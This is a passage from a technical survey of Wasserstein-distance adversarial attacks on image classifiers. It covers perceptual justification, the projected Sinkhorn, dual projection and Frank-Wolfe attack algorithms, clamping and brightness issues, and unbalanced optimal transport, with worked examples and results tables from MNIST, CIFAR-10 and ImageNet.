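| Translation, 5% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 8.1 | 2.2 | 61.6 | 2.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 10.3 | 4.2 | 82.6 | 3.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 3.7 | 0.5 | 38.4 | 0.8 |
| Rotation, 10° | 5.4 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Rotation, 20° | 7.8 | 1.5 | 71.4 | 2.8 |
| Blur, width 3 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 14.8 | 0.8 |
| Blur, width 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 25.4 | 1.6 |
| Blur, width 7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 31.3 | 2.2 |

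Hu and colleagues warn that the raw L2 and Wasserstein numbers are not comparable with each other. Three of the CIFAR-10 L2 figures are also too large for brightness values between 0 and 1, because two images of 3,072 such values can be at most √3,072, or 55.4, apart. The L2 figures must be in other units, perhaps because the inputs were first divided by each channel's standard deviation. Comparisons within the column should still be sound.

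The MNIST translations allow a rough check, since the Wasserstein distance of a shift equals its length in pixels if the digit stays inside the frame. The nominal shifts are 1.4, 2.8 and 5.6 pixels, but the measured distances are about three-quarters of that. Random shifts of up to the nominal amount along each axis would explain this, since their average length is 0.77 of the nominal amount. This explanation is a guess, and it conflicts with Hu and colleagues' description of the transformations as fixed.

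The Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of the transformation, while the L2 distance does not. Moving an MNIST digit four times as far multiplies the Wasserstein distance by about four but only doubles the L2 distance. This is because the L2 distance stops growing once a stroke no longer overlaps its old position. If a single white pixel moves across a black background, the L2 distance is 1.41 whether it moves one pixel or twenty, while the Wasserstein distance rises from 1 to 20.

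The two distances still rank the nine MNIST transformations in almost the same order. The rankings differ more on CIFAR-10, where the heaviest blur has a smaller L2 distance than a 5° rotation (31.3 against 38.4) but nearly three times the Wasserstein distance (2.2 against 0.8). The table includes no greying or pixel noise, so it doesn't show whether natural transformations have a lower transport cost than the perturbations that L-infinity attacks produce.

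All of these distances are also large compared with the CIFAR-10 attack budgets. Hu and colleagues add up the three channels, so their distance of 1.0 for a 5% translation is about 0.33 on the whole-image scale if the channels contribute equally. This is more than 60 times the radius of 0.005 that Wu and colleagues used. The transformations that motivate the Wasserstein budget therefore lie well outside the ball in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. This may partly explain Hu and colleagues' finding that training against Wasserstein attacks rarely makes a classifier robust to those transformations.

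### Transport cost and human perception

The perceptual case for Wasserstein budgets starts from the failings of pixel norms. Hu and colleagues argue that people barely notice slight translations, rotations and blurs, although these produce large L2 distances. Wu and colleagues also call pixel norms a poor proxy for similarity. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) cites 2018 work showing that a small pixel-norm distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. But its remedy is structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, so the failings of pixel norms are not in themselves evidence for transport cost.

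People seem to overlook shifts only when they are very small. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) asked 30 participants, after excluding two who failed a validation test, whether pairs of images were the same. The participants knew that some images might be shifted, but still judged pairs with a one-pixel shift to be the same in 80.7% of responses. This fell to 56.0% for two pixels. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) assumes that shifts of up to five pixels in a 64 by 64 image would leave human similarity judgements essentially unchanged. This is a weaker requirement than not noticing the shift, but the paper doesn't test it.

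A good perceptual budget would also have to exclude changes that people notice, and transport cost does this badly. Wong and colleagues point out that even a small Wasserstein ball allows all of one pixel's mass to move to its neighbours, which also defeats some methods of proving robustness. In a flat grey CIFAR-10 image with every value at 0.47, moving all the brightness of one pixel to the next leaves a black pixel beside a nearly white one, at a transport cost of 1.41 across the three channels. A budget of ε = 0.005 allows five such pairs. Each changes its pixels by 15 times the usual L-infinity limit, and they would probably be visible as specks on the plain background. Shifting an image's whole mass by one pixel, which most people miss, has a transport cost 200 times the budget.

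Transport cost therefore tracks perception reasonably well when it compares a small shift with a larger one, but not when it compares a shift with scattered local changes. Hu and colleagues recognise that natural transformations move brightness more smoothly than the budget requires, and suggest limiting the variance of the plan's movements:

Σ Π(a,b)·‖b − a‖² − ‖Σ Π(a,b)·(b − a)‖²,

where a and b stand for pixel positions and the total mass is 1. A pure translation has zero variance because all the mass moves together. The main obstacle they name is that the constraint is not convex, so it doesn't fit easily into the existing solvers.

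A more basic problem, at least at small radii, is that a variance limit tight enough to exclude scattered changes would also exclude a 5° rotation of an MNIST digit. If 0.5% of the mass moves one pixel in scattered directions, the variance of the displacement is at most 0.005. The rotation moves the mass by at least 0.5 pixels on average, so if the digit turns about its own centre of mass, the variance is at least 0.25.

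There are few direct comparisons of attacked images. *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers* (2021) compares attacks that minimise L2 distance with attacks that minimise Wasserstein distance. On 90 randomly selected images, each kind of attack had the smallest average distance under its own measure, as expected. The paper also reports fewer grey artefacts around digits in the Wasserstein images, based on looking at examples rather than a test with human judges.

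The most relevant human experiment is in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), which enrolled 68 online workers and kept the 42 who passed attention checks. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and strengthened a change to each until they could just notice it. The ten patterns of change ranged from a single red value to the whole image, and two came from adversarial attacks. If a distance matched human perception, the just-noticeable images would all be equally far from their originals under that distance.

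In *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues divided the largest median distance by the smallest for each photograph, so a measure that matched human perception perfectly would have a ratio of 1. The ratio was about 14 for L-infinity, 11 to 18 for L3, 90 to 143 for L2, and about 43,000 to 68,000 for earth mover's distance.

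But this probably wasn't the distance that Wasserstein attacks use. Sen and colleagues define it with a formula for distributions on a line, the same one that SciPy's documentation gives for one-dimensional data. Applied to pixel values, the formula compares how many pixels of each brightness two images contain and ignores where those pixels are. The ratios for earth mover's distance are close to those for the L1 norm (68,457 against 73,853 for the panda, and 42,919 against 46,460 for the cat), as one would expect if the calculation moved brightness values along a scale instead of moving mass across the grid. Sen and colleagues also told participants that only pixel values would change, with no rotation, cropping or other transformation, so the experiment could not have revealed any advantage in handling shifts.

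The experiment is better evidence about L-infinity. Participants typically noticed an attack pattern on the panda when its largest change was 4 of the 255 brightness steps, but noticed changes to a small rectangle on the cat only at 35 steps. The usual L-infinity budget of 8 therefore allows visible patterns on the panda and rules out some changes to the cat that participants typically missed.

Sen and colleagues changed 288 red values in the cat photograph, either scattered at random or grouped around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered changes at a strength of 62 and those around the eyes at 37. No pixel norm can account for this difference, because the same number of changes at the same strength gives the same norm wherever they are. A Wasserstein budget with a ground distance built from pixel coordinates has a similar limitation, since it treats moving a unit of brightness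 by one pixel the same on an eye as anywhere else.

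## Attacks that keep total brightness fixed

Wong and colleagues published the original balanced attack at a conference in June 2019, four months after releasing a preprint. The attack follows the usual PGD loop with L-infinity gradient steps, but it needs a new way to bring the image w produced by each step back into the Wasserstein ball around x.

### The projection problem

The exact projection looks for the image z nearest to w, together with a transport plan proving that z is within the budget:

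minimise over z and Π ≥ 0: ½‖w − z‖₂²,
subject to Π1 = x, Πᵀ1 = z and Σ Π(a,b)·C(a,b) ≤ ε.

The plan is part of the unknown, so a single 28 by 28 digit has 615,440 unknowns. Off-the-shelf software for quadratic problems could solve this, but PGD would need a solution at every step for every image, which Wong and colleagues considered prohibitively expensive. They instead added an entropic term, an idea that Cuturi had used in 2013 to compute Wasserstein distances quickly. The new objective, under the same constraints, is

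½‖w − z‖₂² + η Σ Π(a,b)·log Π(a,b).

The added term is lower for plans that spread mass evenly over many entries, so a larger η gives a more diffuse plan. Wong and colleagues write the weight η as 1/λ, with λ = 1,000 for MNIST and 3,000 for CIFAR-10, so their η is 0.001 and about 0.0003. The constraints are the same, so the solution is still inside the ball, but it is no longer the point in it nearest to w.

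### The dual variables and the three updates

The entropic problem has a much smaller equivalent, its dual, with one variable per constraint. Each pixel a has a variable αₐ for its row sum, each pixel b has a variable β_b for its column sum, and a single variable ψ ≥ 0 acts as a price on transport. For a 28 by 28 digit that makes 1,569 unknowns. Setting the derivatives of the Lagrangian to zero gives the plan and the image in terms of these variables:

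Π(a,b) = exp(αₐ)·K(a,b)·exp(β_b), where K(a,b) = exp(−ψC(a,b) − 1),
z_b = w_b − ηβ_b.

The entries of the matrix K are smaller for longer moves, and a higher ψ makes the entries fall faster with distance. The factor exp(αₐ) rescales row a, and exp(β_b) rescales column b. Wong and colleagues' algorithm, Projected Sinkhorn, starts from αₐ = β_b = log(1/n) and ψ = 1, then cycles through three updates.

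1. **Rows.** Set αₐ = log xₐ − log Σ_b K(a,b)·exp(β_b). Row a of the plan now adds up to xₐ, so the plan accounts for exactly the mass that pixel a had.
2. **Columns.** Choose β_b so that w_b − ηβ_b = exp(β_b)·Σₐ exp(αₐ)·K(a,b). The left side is the brightness of pixel b in the projected image, and the right side is the mass that the plan delivers there. As β_b rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so there is exactly one solution. It has a formula in terms of the Lambert W function, the inverse of t·exp(t).
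3. **Price.** Replace ψ with ψ + t·(Σ Π(a,b)·C(a,b) − ε) / Σ Π(a,b)·C(a,b)². This is a Newton step. If the plan costs more than ε, the price of transport goes up, and if it costs less, the price comes down. The algorithm halves t as often as necessary to keep ψ from going negative.

When the variables settle, the algorithm returns z = w − ηβ. The ordinary Sinkhorn iteration alternates row and column updates towards two fixed images. Here the column target z depends on β, which is why the column update is harder, and the budget requires the extra price update. One round takes eight operations on n by n matrices, against two for ordinary Sinkhorn. (The row update in the main text of the paper lacks the log xₐ term and a minus sign, but the pseudocode has both.)

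### How the entropic term wastes budget

A two-pixel image shows the error that the approximation introduces. Let x = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (0.2, 0.8), with a budget of ε = 0.1, and suppose that moving one unit of mass uses one unit of budget. The exact projection moves 0.1 of x's mass from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and gives z = (0.4, 0.6).

With η = 1, the entropic solution moves 0.072 from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and 0.028 back. The two flows use the full budget of 0.1 but partly cancel, so the image changes by only 0.043, to about (0.457, 0.543). The entropic plan's transport cost can therefore be far above the true Wasserstein distance when regularisation is strong. With η = 0.1, the return flow nearly disappears and the answer is almost exact.

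η must be much smaller for real images than in this toy example. Wu and colleagues analyse a uniform image with n pixels of mass 1/n, with w = x. A plan that leaves everything in place then has a squared distance of zero, but its entropic sum is −log n, the highest possible value. The entropic term therefore dominates the objective, and more so as n grows. If w is far from x, the squared distance is larger and the approximation does less harm.

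### Results of the original attack

Wong and colleagues began attacking each test image with a small radius and enlarged the radius in stages until the classifier made a mistake or the attack ran out of steps. The radius grew from 0.3 to 2 over 200 steps on MNIST, and from 0.001 to 0.53 over 400 steps on CIFAR-10.

Their MNIST classifier, a small network with two convolutional layers, had a clean accuracy of 98.9%. The attack fooled it on 50% of images at ε = 0.5 and on 94% at ε = 1. Binarisation, which rounds every pixel to black or white before classification, made little difference. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network with a clean accuracy of 94.7%. The attack fooled it on 25% of images at ε = 0.01 and reduced its accuracy to 3% at ε = 0.1.

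These figures show that the networks are vulnerable at those radii, but not how small a radius would be enough. Later attacks got similar results with much smaller radii.

### Hidden brightness

Hu and colleagues (April 2020) found a gap in the definition of the ball. The distance compares images after dividing each by its total brightness, so an image and a dimmed copy of it are at distance zero. When Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of every MNIST test image by 30, the classifier that Wong and colleagues had adversarially trained to resist their own attack misclassified 86% of the dimmed images.

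This is more a problem with the definition than with the classifier. At a thirtieth of its brightness, a white stroke is only eight or nine steps above black on the 255-step scale, so a person might struggle to read the digit too. Wong and colleagues' attack did not exploit this gap in the definition, because it multiplies its output by the original image's total brightness. But a threat model should still exclude such images explicitly, because a claim of robustness within the ball covers every image in it.

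The repaired ball adds two conditions to the distance limit:

B(x, ε) = all z with W(x, z) ≤ ε, the same total brightness as x, and every pixel value between 0 and 1.

Keeping the total fixed rules out dimming altogether.

As written, the repair leaves a smaller gap for colour images, because Hu and colleagues normalise the red, green and blue channels separately but fix only the total over all three. In a flat grey image with every value at 0.4, raising red to 0.6 and lowering blue to 0.2 keeps the overall total. Each channel is still uniform after normalisation, so this strongly tinted image is at distance zero from the original. Fixing each channel's total would close the gap.

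### Clamped pixels

Wong and colleagues clamped pixel values to between 0 and 1, as is standard for L-infinity and L2 attacks. But clamping removes mass, which can change the Wasserstein distance a lot.

Suppose a row of pixels is black except for two small patches. Pixels 1 and 2 have brightness 0.5 and 1, and so do pixels 20 and 21. The attacker moves 0.5 from pixel 1 to pixel 2. This moves a sixth of the total mass by one pixel, so the Wasserstein distance is about 0.17. Pixel 2 now has brightness 1.5, and clamping cuts it to 1, which leaves the left patch with 40% of the remaining brightness instead of half. After normalisation, a tenth of the mass has to cross the gap between the patches, and the distance rises to about 2.03, roughly twelve times what it was before clamping.

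Hu and colleagues found that clamping rarely mattered for the original attack, because its images often used less than half of the budget. Stronger attacks use all of it. When they used the original projection followed by clamping, their images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and in some cases by more than 200%. A strong attack that clamps can therefore appear more successful than it is. Wu and colleagues also object to clamping because, without normalisation, the clamped image and the original have different total brightness, so the balanced distance between them is undefined.

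### Constrained Sinkhorn

Hu and colleagues removed the need for clamping by adding a cap to the projection. In normalised units a fully white pixel has mass r, which is 1 divided by the total brightness of x, and the projection now also requires z_b ≤ r for every pixel b. (Their formula for r has the total of w, but the surrounding text refers to the original image.)

The cap adds a dual variable φ_b ≥ 0 for each pixel, and the projected image becomes

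z_b = w_b − η(β_b + φ_b).

For a pixel below the cap, φ_b is zero and the column update is the same as before. If a pixel would exceed the cap, the update rescales its column to sum to r, and φ_b makes up the difference. The row and price updates do not change.

In either version, the constraints hold exactly only after the algorithm converges, so Hu and colleagues kept iterating until the plan was at most 1% over budget and the total mass was within 0.01 of 1. To save time, they started each projection from the dual variables of the previous PGD step. Attacking the MNIST test set took 34 minutes with the original projection, 78 with the cap, and 38 with the cap and the reused variables.

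Hu and colleagues measured strength by the mean radius needed to fool a standard MNIST classifier, where lower means stronger. The cap raised the radius only slightly, from 0.443 to 0.460. Replacing the sign of the gradient with an L2 step, large enough to add as much as 6% of the image's total mass to a single pixel, then cut it to 0.135. This probably helps so much because a small Wasserstein ball doesn't allow large changes to every pixel, so the projection has to undo most of what a sign step changes.

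### Measuring the projection error

Wu and colleagues (2020) tested the projection without a classifier. They generated two random 20 by 20 images, each with a total mass of 1, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797. Then they projected one onto balls around the other and used an exact solver to measure the distance between the projected image and the other image. They repeated this with smaller and smaller values of η.

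| Radius of the ball | Correct distance after projection | Projected Sinkhorn, largest to smallest η | Both methods of Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.267, 0.402, 0.437 | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.797 | 0.356, 0.498, 0.555 | 0.797 |

At radius 0.5 the image starts outside the ball, so its projection should land on the edge, but projected Sinkhorn put it well inside. Smaller η reduced the error but raised the number of iterations from 28 to 205, and at η = 0.00005 the calculation failed numerically.

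The errors at radius 1 are more damaging for an attack. The image starts inside the ball, so a correct projection would leave it unchanged, but projected Sinkhorn pulled it 30% to 55% closer to the centre. In a PGD loop, this pull undoes some of the progress at every step. Accordingly, Wu and colleagues found that the original attack barely reduced a classifier's accuracy when it took small steps. Larger steps worked better but made the search erratic.

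They also checked how much of the budget each attack used on the first 100 MNIST test images at ε = 0.5. The original attack's images were at a true distance of only 0.11 on average, about a fifth of the budget.

### Optimising over the plan

Wu and colleagues avoided the image-space projection by making the plan itself the thing that the attacker searches for. Any plan whose rows add up to x determines an attacked image, z = Πᵀ1, so the attack becomes

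maximise over Π ≥ 0: L(f(Πᵀ1), y),
subject to Π1 = x and Σ Π(a,b)·C(a,b) ≤ δ,

where δ is ε times the total brightness of x. This has the same solutions as the original problem, apart from the limit on pixel values. The gradient is no harder to compute, because the rate at which the loss rises with Π(a,b) is just its rate of increase at the destination pixel b. And with z gone, there is no constraint on the columns. The rows are linked only by the shared budget, which makes the problem much easier to break up.

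**Dual projection** is the PGD version. After a gradient step turns the plan into a table G, the attack finds the feasible plan nearest to G. As in projected Sinkhorn, a penalty on transport, weighted by ψ, replaces the budget constraint. For a fixed ψ, the best choice for row a is the non-negative row with sum xₐ that is nearest to row a of G − ψC. The attack finds this row by subtracting a constant from every entry of row a of G − ψC and setting negative results to zero, with the constant chosen so that the result sums to xₐ.

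Suppose a pixel with mass 0.6 can keep its mass or send it to either of two neighbours, and its row of G − ψC is (0.7, 0.3, −0.2). Subtracting 0.2 and setting the negative entry to zero gives (0.5, 0.1, 0), so the pixel sends 0.1 to one neighbour. If each move has transport cost 1 and ψ rises by 0.2, the row becomes (0.7, 0.1, −0.4). Subtracting 0.1 and setting the negative entry to zero now gives (0.6, 0, 0), so the pixel keeps all its mass.

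Raising ψ never increases the plan's transport cost, so the right value is easy to find by bisection. The algorithm starts with an interval that must contain the value and tries the midpoint. It keeps the upper half if the plan's transport cost exceeds the limit, and the lower half otherwise. In practice this took 15 rounds, compared with 80 to 116 for projected Sinkhorn on MNIST. Each round was also five to seven times faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about twice as fast on ImageNet, although projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per round on ImageNet with a different GPU.

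Wu and colleagues correctly call this projection exact, but it finds the nearest transport plan instead of the nearest image. To reproduce the image-space projection in their test with random images, they had to run the whole attack loop on the squared distance until it converged.

**Frank-Wolfe** needs no projection. At step t, it approximates the loss with a linear function, finds the feasible plan that maximizes this approximation, and moves the current plan a fraction 2/(t + 1) of the way towards it. The new plan is a weighted average of two feasible plans, which is always feasible, so the attack stays inside the ball.

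Finding the best plan for a linear loss also reduces to finding a multiplier ψ on the transport cost. For a given ψ, each pixel a should send all its mass to the destination b with the highest g_b − ψC(a,b), where g_b is the gradient at pixel b. But destinations tie at the optimal ψ. Wu and colleagues give an example with one unit of mass, a budget of 0.5 and a gain of 2 from moving the mass one pixel. The correct plan moves half the mass. At the optimal ψ of 2, moving and staying are equally good, so ψ alone does not determine the split, and a tiny rounding error could send the whole unit and use twice the budget.

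A small entropic term breaks the ties. Each pixel a sends mass to each destination b in proportion to exp((g_b − ψC(a,b))/η), with η = 0.001, and bisection again finds ψ. Unlike in projected Sinkhorn, a smaller η does not slow the solver.

### Attack strength on undefended networks

Wu and colleagues attacked the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as Wong and colleagues. They also attacked ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, using the first 100 validation images of ImageNet, on which its clean accuracy was 72%. The table gives adversarial accuracy in per cent. For projected Sinkhorn, it shows results for the setting Wong and colleagues used and for the smallest η with any results.

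| Data and radius | Projected Sinkhorn, original η | Projected Sinkhorn, smallest η | Dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 40.1 | failed | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | not applicable | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
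| ImageNet, 0.005 | not applicable | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

In the main comparison, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.005, dual projection reduced accuracy to 3.4% and projected Sinkhorn reduced it to 65.6%. Wu and colleagues had already retuned projected Sinkhorn for this result; with the original η, accuracy was 85.7%. Wong and colleagues had needed a radius of 0.1, twenty times as large, to reduce the same network's accuracy to 3%.

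The ImageNet results were the first for a Wasserstein attack, according to Wu and colleagues, but they come from a very small sample. The projected Sinkhorn baseline may have run on a different set of images, because some of its ImageNet accuracies, such as 61.2% and 38.1%, are impossible with 100 images, while all of them would fit a count out of 147. The gap between 7% and 38.1% is too wide for a different image set to change the conclusion.

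A bigger caveat is that the comparison varies the step as well as the projection. Wu and colleagues used sign steps with projected Sinkhorn, as Wong and colleagues had, but used steps proportional to the gradient with dual projection. Hu and colleagues had shown that changing only the step, with an entropic projection, could cut the mean radius on MNIST from 0.460 to 0.135. The step therefore probably explains some of the gap in the table.

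Neither group tested the other's attack, but their MNIST results can be roughly compared. The area under the accuracy curve for dual projection gives a mean radius of about 0.13, almost the same as the 0.135 of Hu and colleagues. The 0.13 figure is estimated from only five radii, and the two classifiers may differ. Still, the comparison suggests that an entropic projection with well-chosen steps can be about as strong as an exact one, at least on small greyscale images.

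### The cost of valid pixel values

The plan-based attacks do not enforce the upper limit on pixel values during the search. In the check on 100 MNIST images, the brightest pixel from dual projection reached 4.1 times full white, and in one image 15.8% of the mass was above the limit.

Wu and colleagues therefore correct the plan at the end by projecting it onto the plans that also satisfy Πᵀ1 ≤ 1. This links the columns again, and the solver may need a few hundred rounds, so they run it once instead of at every step. The correction weakens the attacks, as the figures for dual projection show.

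| Data and radius | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 25.9 | 30.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The effect is largest on MNIST at small radii, because the strokes contain many white pixels that cannot take any more mass. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct projected Sinkhorn's images, so they let the attack break the brightness limit, which gave it an unfair advantage. If projected Sinkhorn were held to the limit, the classifier's accuracy might be even higher than the table of attack strengths suggests.

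Correcting only at the end can also miss more damaging valid images, because the search optimises for images outside the permitted range and the nearest valid plan may be a poor attack. Against one adversarially trained network, the corrected Frank-Wolfe attack got weaker as the budget grew. The corrected accuracies are therefore upper bounds, and an attack that enforced the limit throughout, as constrained Sinkhorn does, might lower them.

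### Do the perturbations follow shapes?

In the images behind the dispute over the perturbations' shapes, Wong and colleagues' attack changed the strokes of an MNIST digit, while an L-infinity attack also changed the background. Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 perturbations had a similar structure. Wu and colleagues explain how heavy entropic regularisation, rather than the Wasserstein metric, could produce this structure.

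A strong entropic term makes every pixel spread some of its mass evenly over its neighbours. Take the row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and let each pixel send 5% of its mass to each neighbour. Inside the white block, every pixel receives as much as it sends. At the edge, pixel 3 sends 0.05 to pixel 4 and gets nothing back, so the change is (0, 0, −0.05, 0.05, 0, 0). In a photograph, the same process leaves flat areas unchanged and produces a perturbation that follows the outlines of objects, regardless of the classifier's gradient.

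The best evidence is Wu and colleagues' test with Frank-Wolfe, which produced sparse perturbations at η = 0.001 and perturbations that traced shapes at η = 10. The metric was the same in both cases, so it cannot have caused the difference. However, the evidence is visual and covers only a handful of images. For the projected Sinkhorn pictures, they also used smaller steps and 1,000 iterations to make the effect clear. At the usual step size, the perturbations were dense and blurry but did not always trace shapes clearly.

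Wong and colleagues are still partly right about MNIST. A black background has no mass to move, and the 5 by 5 window keeps mass close to its starting pixel, so a balanced attack can only change the strokes and a narrow band around them. This restriction comes from transport itself and holds for any η. In most photographs, nearly every pixel has some brightness, so the restriction doesn't apply and the case for regularisation is much stronger.

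### Later attacks and newer classifiers

The main results on undefended networks date from 2019 and 2020, and all are for convolutional networks. Later work has mostly reused the attacks. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) ran the attack of Wong and colleagues on part of ImageNet at ε = 0.1 to test methods that try to recover the original image from an attacked one. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) used dual projection to evaluate a defence on CIFAR-10, again with convolutional networks (ResNet-18).

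*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) introduces a balanced attack designed for speed. It describes a perturbation by the flows of mass that produce it and runs PGD on those flows. The budget then becomes an L1 limit on the flows, and projecting onto this limit takes much less computation than projecting onto a Wasserstein ball. With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, the new attack was about 160 times faster per image than the attack of Wong and colleagues, but its perturbations were about 1.2 times as large. The paper describes these as first experiments, and they don't establish that the attack is strong, since Wu and colleagues improved so much on the same baseline.

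There seems to be no published test of a balanced, image-level Wasserstein attack on a vision transformer, the main newer alternative to convolutional networks. The closest experiments used other budgets. Bai and colleagues attacked XCiT, a transformer design, under a distribution-level budget. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) attacked a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with Frank-Wolfe under an L1 budget. Five steps at the largest budget, a total change of 64/255 (about 0.25) over the whole image, lowered its accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%. A Wasserstein budget of 0.005 allows a total change of about 14 on a typical CIFAR-10 image, so this result is almost no evidence of how the transformer would perform under that budget.

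Broader evaluations have not filled the gap. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports accuracy under twelve kinds of attack, including recolouring, elastic distortion and simulated snow, but no Wasserstein attack. Vision transformers may well be just as vulnerable as older networks, since Wasserstein attacks need only a gradient, but the published accuracies under these attacks are for networks that were already standard in 2019.

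## Unbalanced optimal transport between images

Balanced transport requires two images to have the same total mass, which real images almost never do. A cloud passing over a scene changes the total brightness, and so does a gradient step in an attack, because nothing makes its increases in pixel values equal its decreases. In a CIFAR-10 image with a total mass of about 1,444, raising every value by one of the 255 brightness steps adds about 12 units of mass. Balanced transport cannot produce this change, even though hardly anyone would notice it.

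### Three responses to unequal mass

The simplest way to handle images with unequal total brightness is to divide each image by its total, as Wong and colleagues do. Subramanyam objects that this loses information, and the dimmed MNIST digits of Hu and colleagues are a clear example.

Another response is to transport only part of the mass. The earth mover's distance of Rubner and colleagues moves an amount of mass equal to the smaller total and divides the transport cost by that amount. It ignores the surplus, so adding brightness anywhere in an image leaves it at distance zero from the original. Pele and Werman (2008) added a penalty for the difference in total mass. Figalli (2010) analysed a more general problem, in which the user fixes how much mass to move and the optimal plan determines which mass moves.

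The third response keeps all the mass in the problem but penalises any that the transport plan doesn't account for. Benamou did this in 2003 with a squared-difference penalty. *Learning with a Wasserstein Loss* (Frogner, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used a logarithmic penalty instead, along with entropic regularisation. The loss was for training models that predict several labels at once, so the mass was on labels rather than pixels.

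Chizat, Peyré and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Algorithms for Unbalanced Optimal Transport Problems*, showed that many of these proposals have the same form, a transport cost plus a penalty for each marginal. If any deviation from a marginal has an infinite penalty, the problem is balanced transport. If the penalty is proportional to the amount of missing or extra mass, the problem is partial transport, and the size of the penalty determines how much mass moves. Subramanyam's unbalanced attack uses the logarithmic penalty.

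### The penalised problem

Let r = Π1 be the row sums of a plan and q = Πᵀ1 its column sums. The unbalanced problem is

minimise over Π ≥ 0: Σ Π(a,b)·C(a,b) + τ·KL(r‖x) + τ·KL(q‖z),

where KL is the generalised Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(r‖x) = Σ (rₐ·log(rₐ/xₐ) − rₐ + xₐ).

The plan destroys some of pixel a's mass if rₐ is less than xₐ, and creates some of the target's mass at pixel b if q_b is less than z_b. The marginal penalty τ determines how strongly both are discouraged.

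For a two-pixel image x = (0.6, 0.4) and a plan with row sums (0.5, 0.4), the second pixel matches and adds nothing to the penalty, while the first adds 0.5·log(0.5/0.6) − 0.5 + 0.6, or about 0.0088. Without the last two terms, the first pixel would add −0.091, and the penalty would favor destroying mass. In the ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergence these terms cancel because both totals are 1. If the first row sum were 0.7, it would add 0.0079, so a surplus of 0.1 is penalized slightly less than a shortfall of 0.1.

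If a plan leaves out the first pixel, the divergence is 0.6, the pixel's whole mass. But if a plan takes any mass from a pixel that is black in x, or delivers any to a pixel that is black in z, the divergence is infinite. A pixel that is black in one image can therefore change only if mass is created or destroyed where the other image is bright, or if mass arrives from elsewhere.

### One pixel to another

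The role of τ is easiest to see when each image has a single bright pixel. Suppose x has mass a at pixel 1, z has mass b at pixel 2, and moving one unit between them costs c. (Here a and b stand for masses, not pixel labels.) The only entry of the plan that can be positive is the mass m that moves from pixel 1 to pixel 2, and the total price is

P(m) = cm + τ(m·log(m/a) − m + a) + τ(m·log(m/b) − m + b).

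The derivative is c + τ·log(m²/(ab)). Setting it to zero gives the mass transported:

m = √(ab)·exp(−c/2τ).

At this m, the two logarithmic terms add up to −cm and cancel the transport cost, leaving

P = τ(a + b − 2√(ab)·exp(−c/2τ)).

This agrees with a general identity that Pham, Le and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Unbalanced Optimal Transport*. For any two images, the minimum value of the unbalanced transport objective plus 2τ times the mass in the optimal plan equals τ times the images' combined mass.

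With a = 0.8, b = 0.2, c = 1 and τ = 1, the plan moves a mass of 0.243 from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and destroys the remaining 0.557 at pixel 1. The mass that arrives exceeds the target of 0.2 by 0.043, which adds a small penalty. The total objective value is 0.515.

### How far τ lets mass travel

The factor exp(−c/2τ) determines how much of the mass moves. When a = b = 1, it is simply the share transported.

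| Cost of the move, c | τ | exp(−c/2τ) | Total price for a = b = 1 | Balanced cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 0.020 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.787 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.951 | 0.975 | 1 |
| 1/28 | 0.01 | 0.168 | 0.017 | 0.036 |

At τ = 0.01, moving mass by one pixel has cost 1, which is so much higher than the penalty for destroying and recreating it that essentially no mass moves. Subramanyam's attack uses this τ, and its stated cost matrix uses pixel coordinates. The last row shows the same τ with coordinates rescaled so that an MNIST digit is one unit wide. A one-pixel move then has cost 1/28, and about 17% of the mass moves.

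The plan depends only on the ratio of the transport cost c to τ, so a value of τ means little without the units of the cost matrix. Half the mass moves when c is about 1.4τ, so if a one-pixel move has cost 1, τ must be about 0.72 for half the mass to move.

Partial transport has a sharp threshold instead. If each unit of missing mass incurs a penalty of τ, leaving one unit untransported adds τ at the source and τ at the destination. The plan therefore moves the whole unit if c is below 2τ and none of it if c is above 2τ. The Kullback-Leibler penalty replaces this cutoff with an exponential decline, but relocating one unit still adds at most 2τ to the objective, since destroying it and creating another is always possible.

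This cap removes the sensitivity to distance that motivated Wasserstein budgets. The following values show how much of the budget it takes to move one fully white pixel on a black background.

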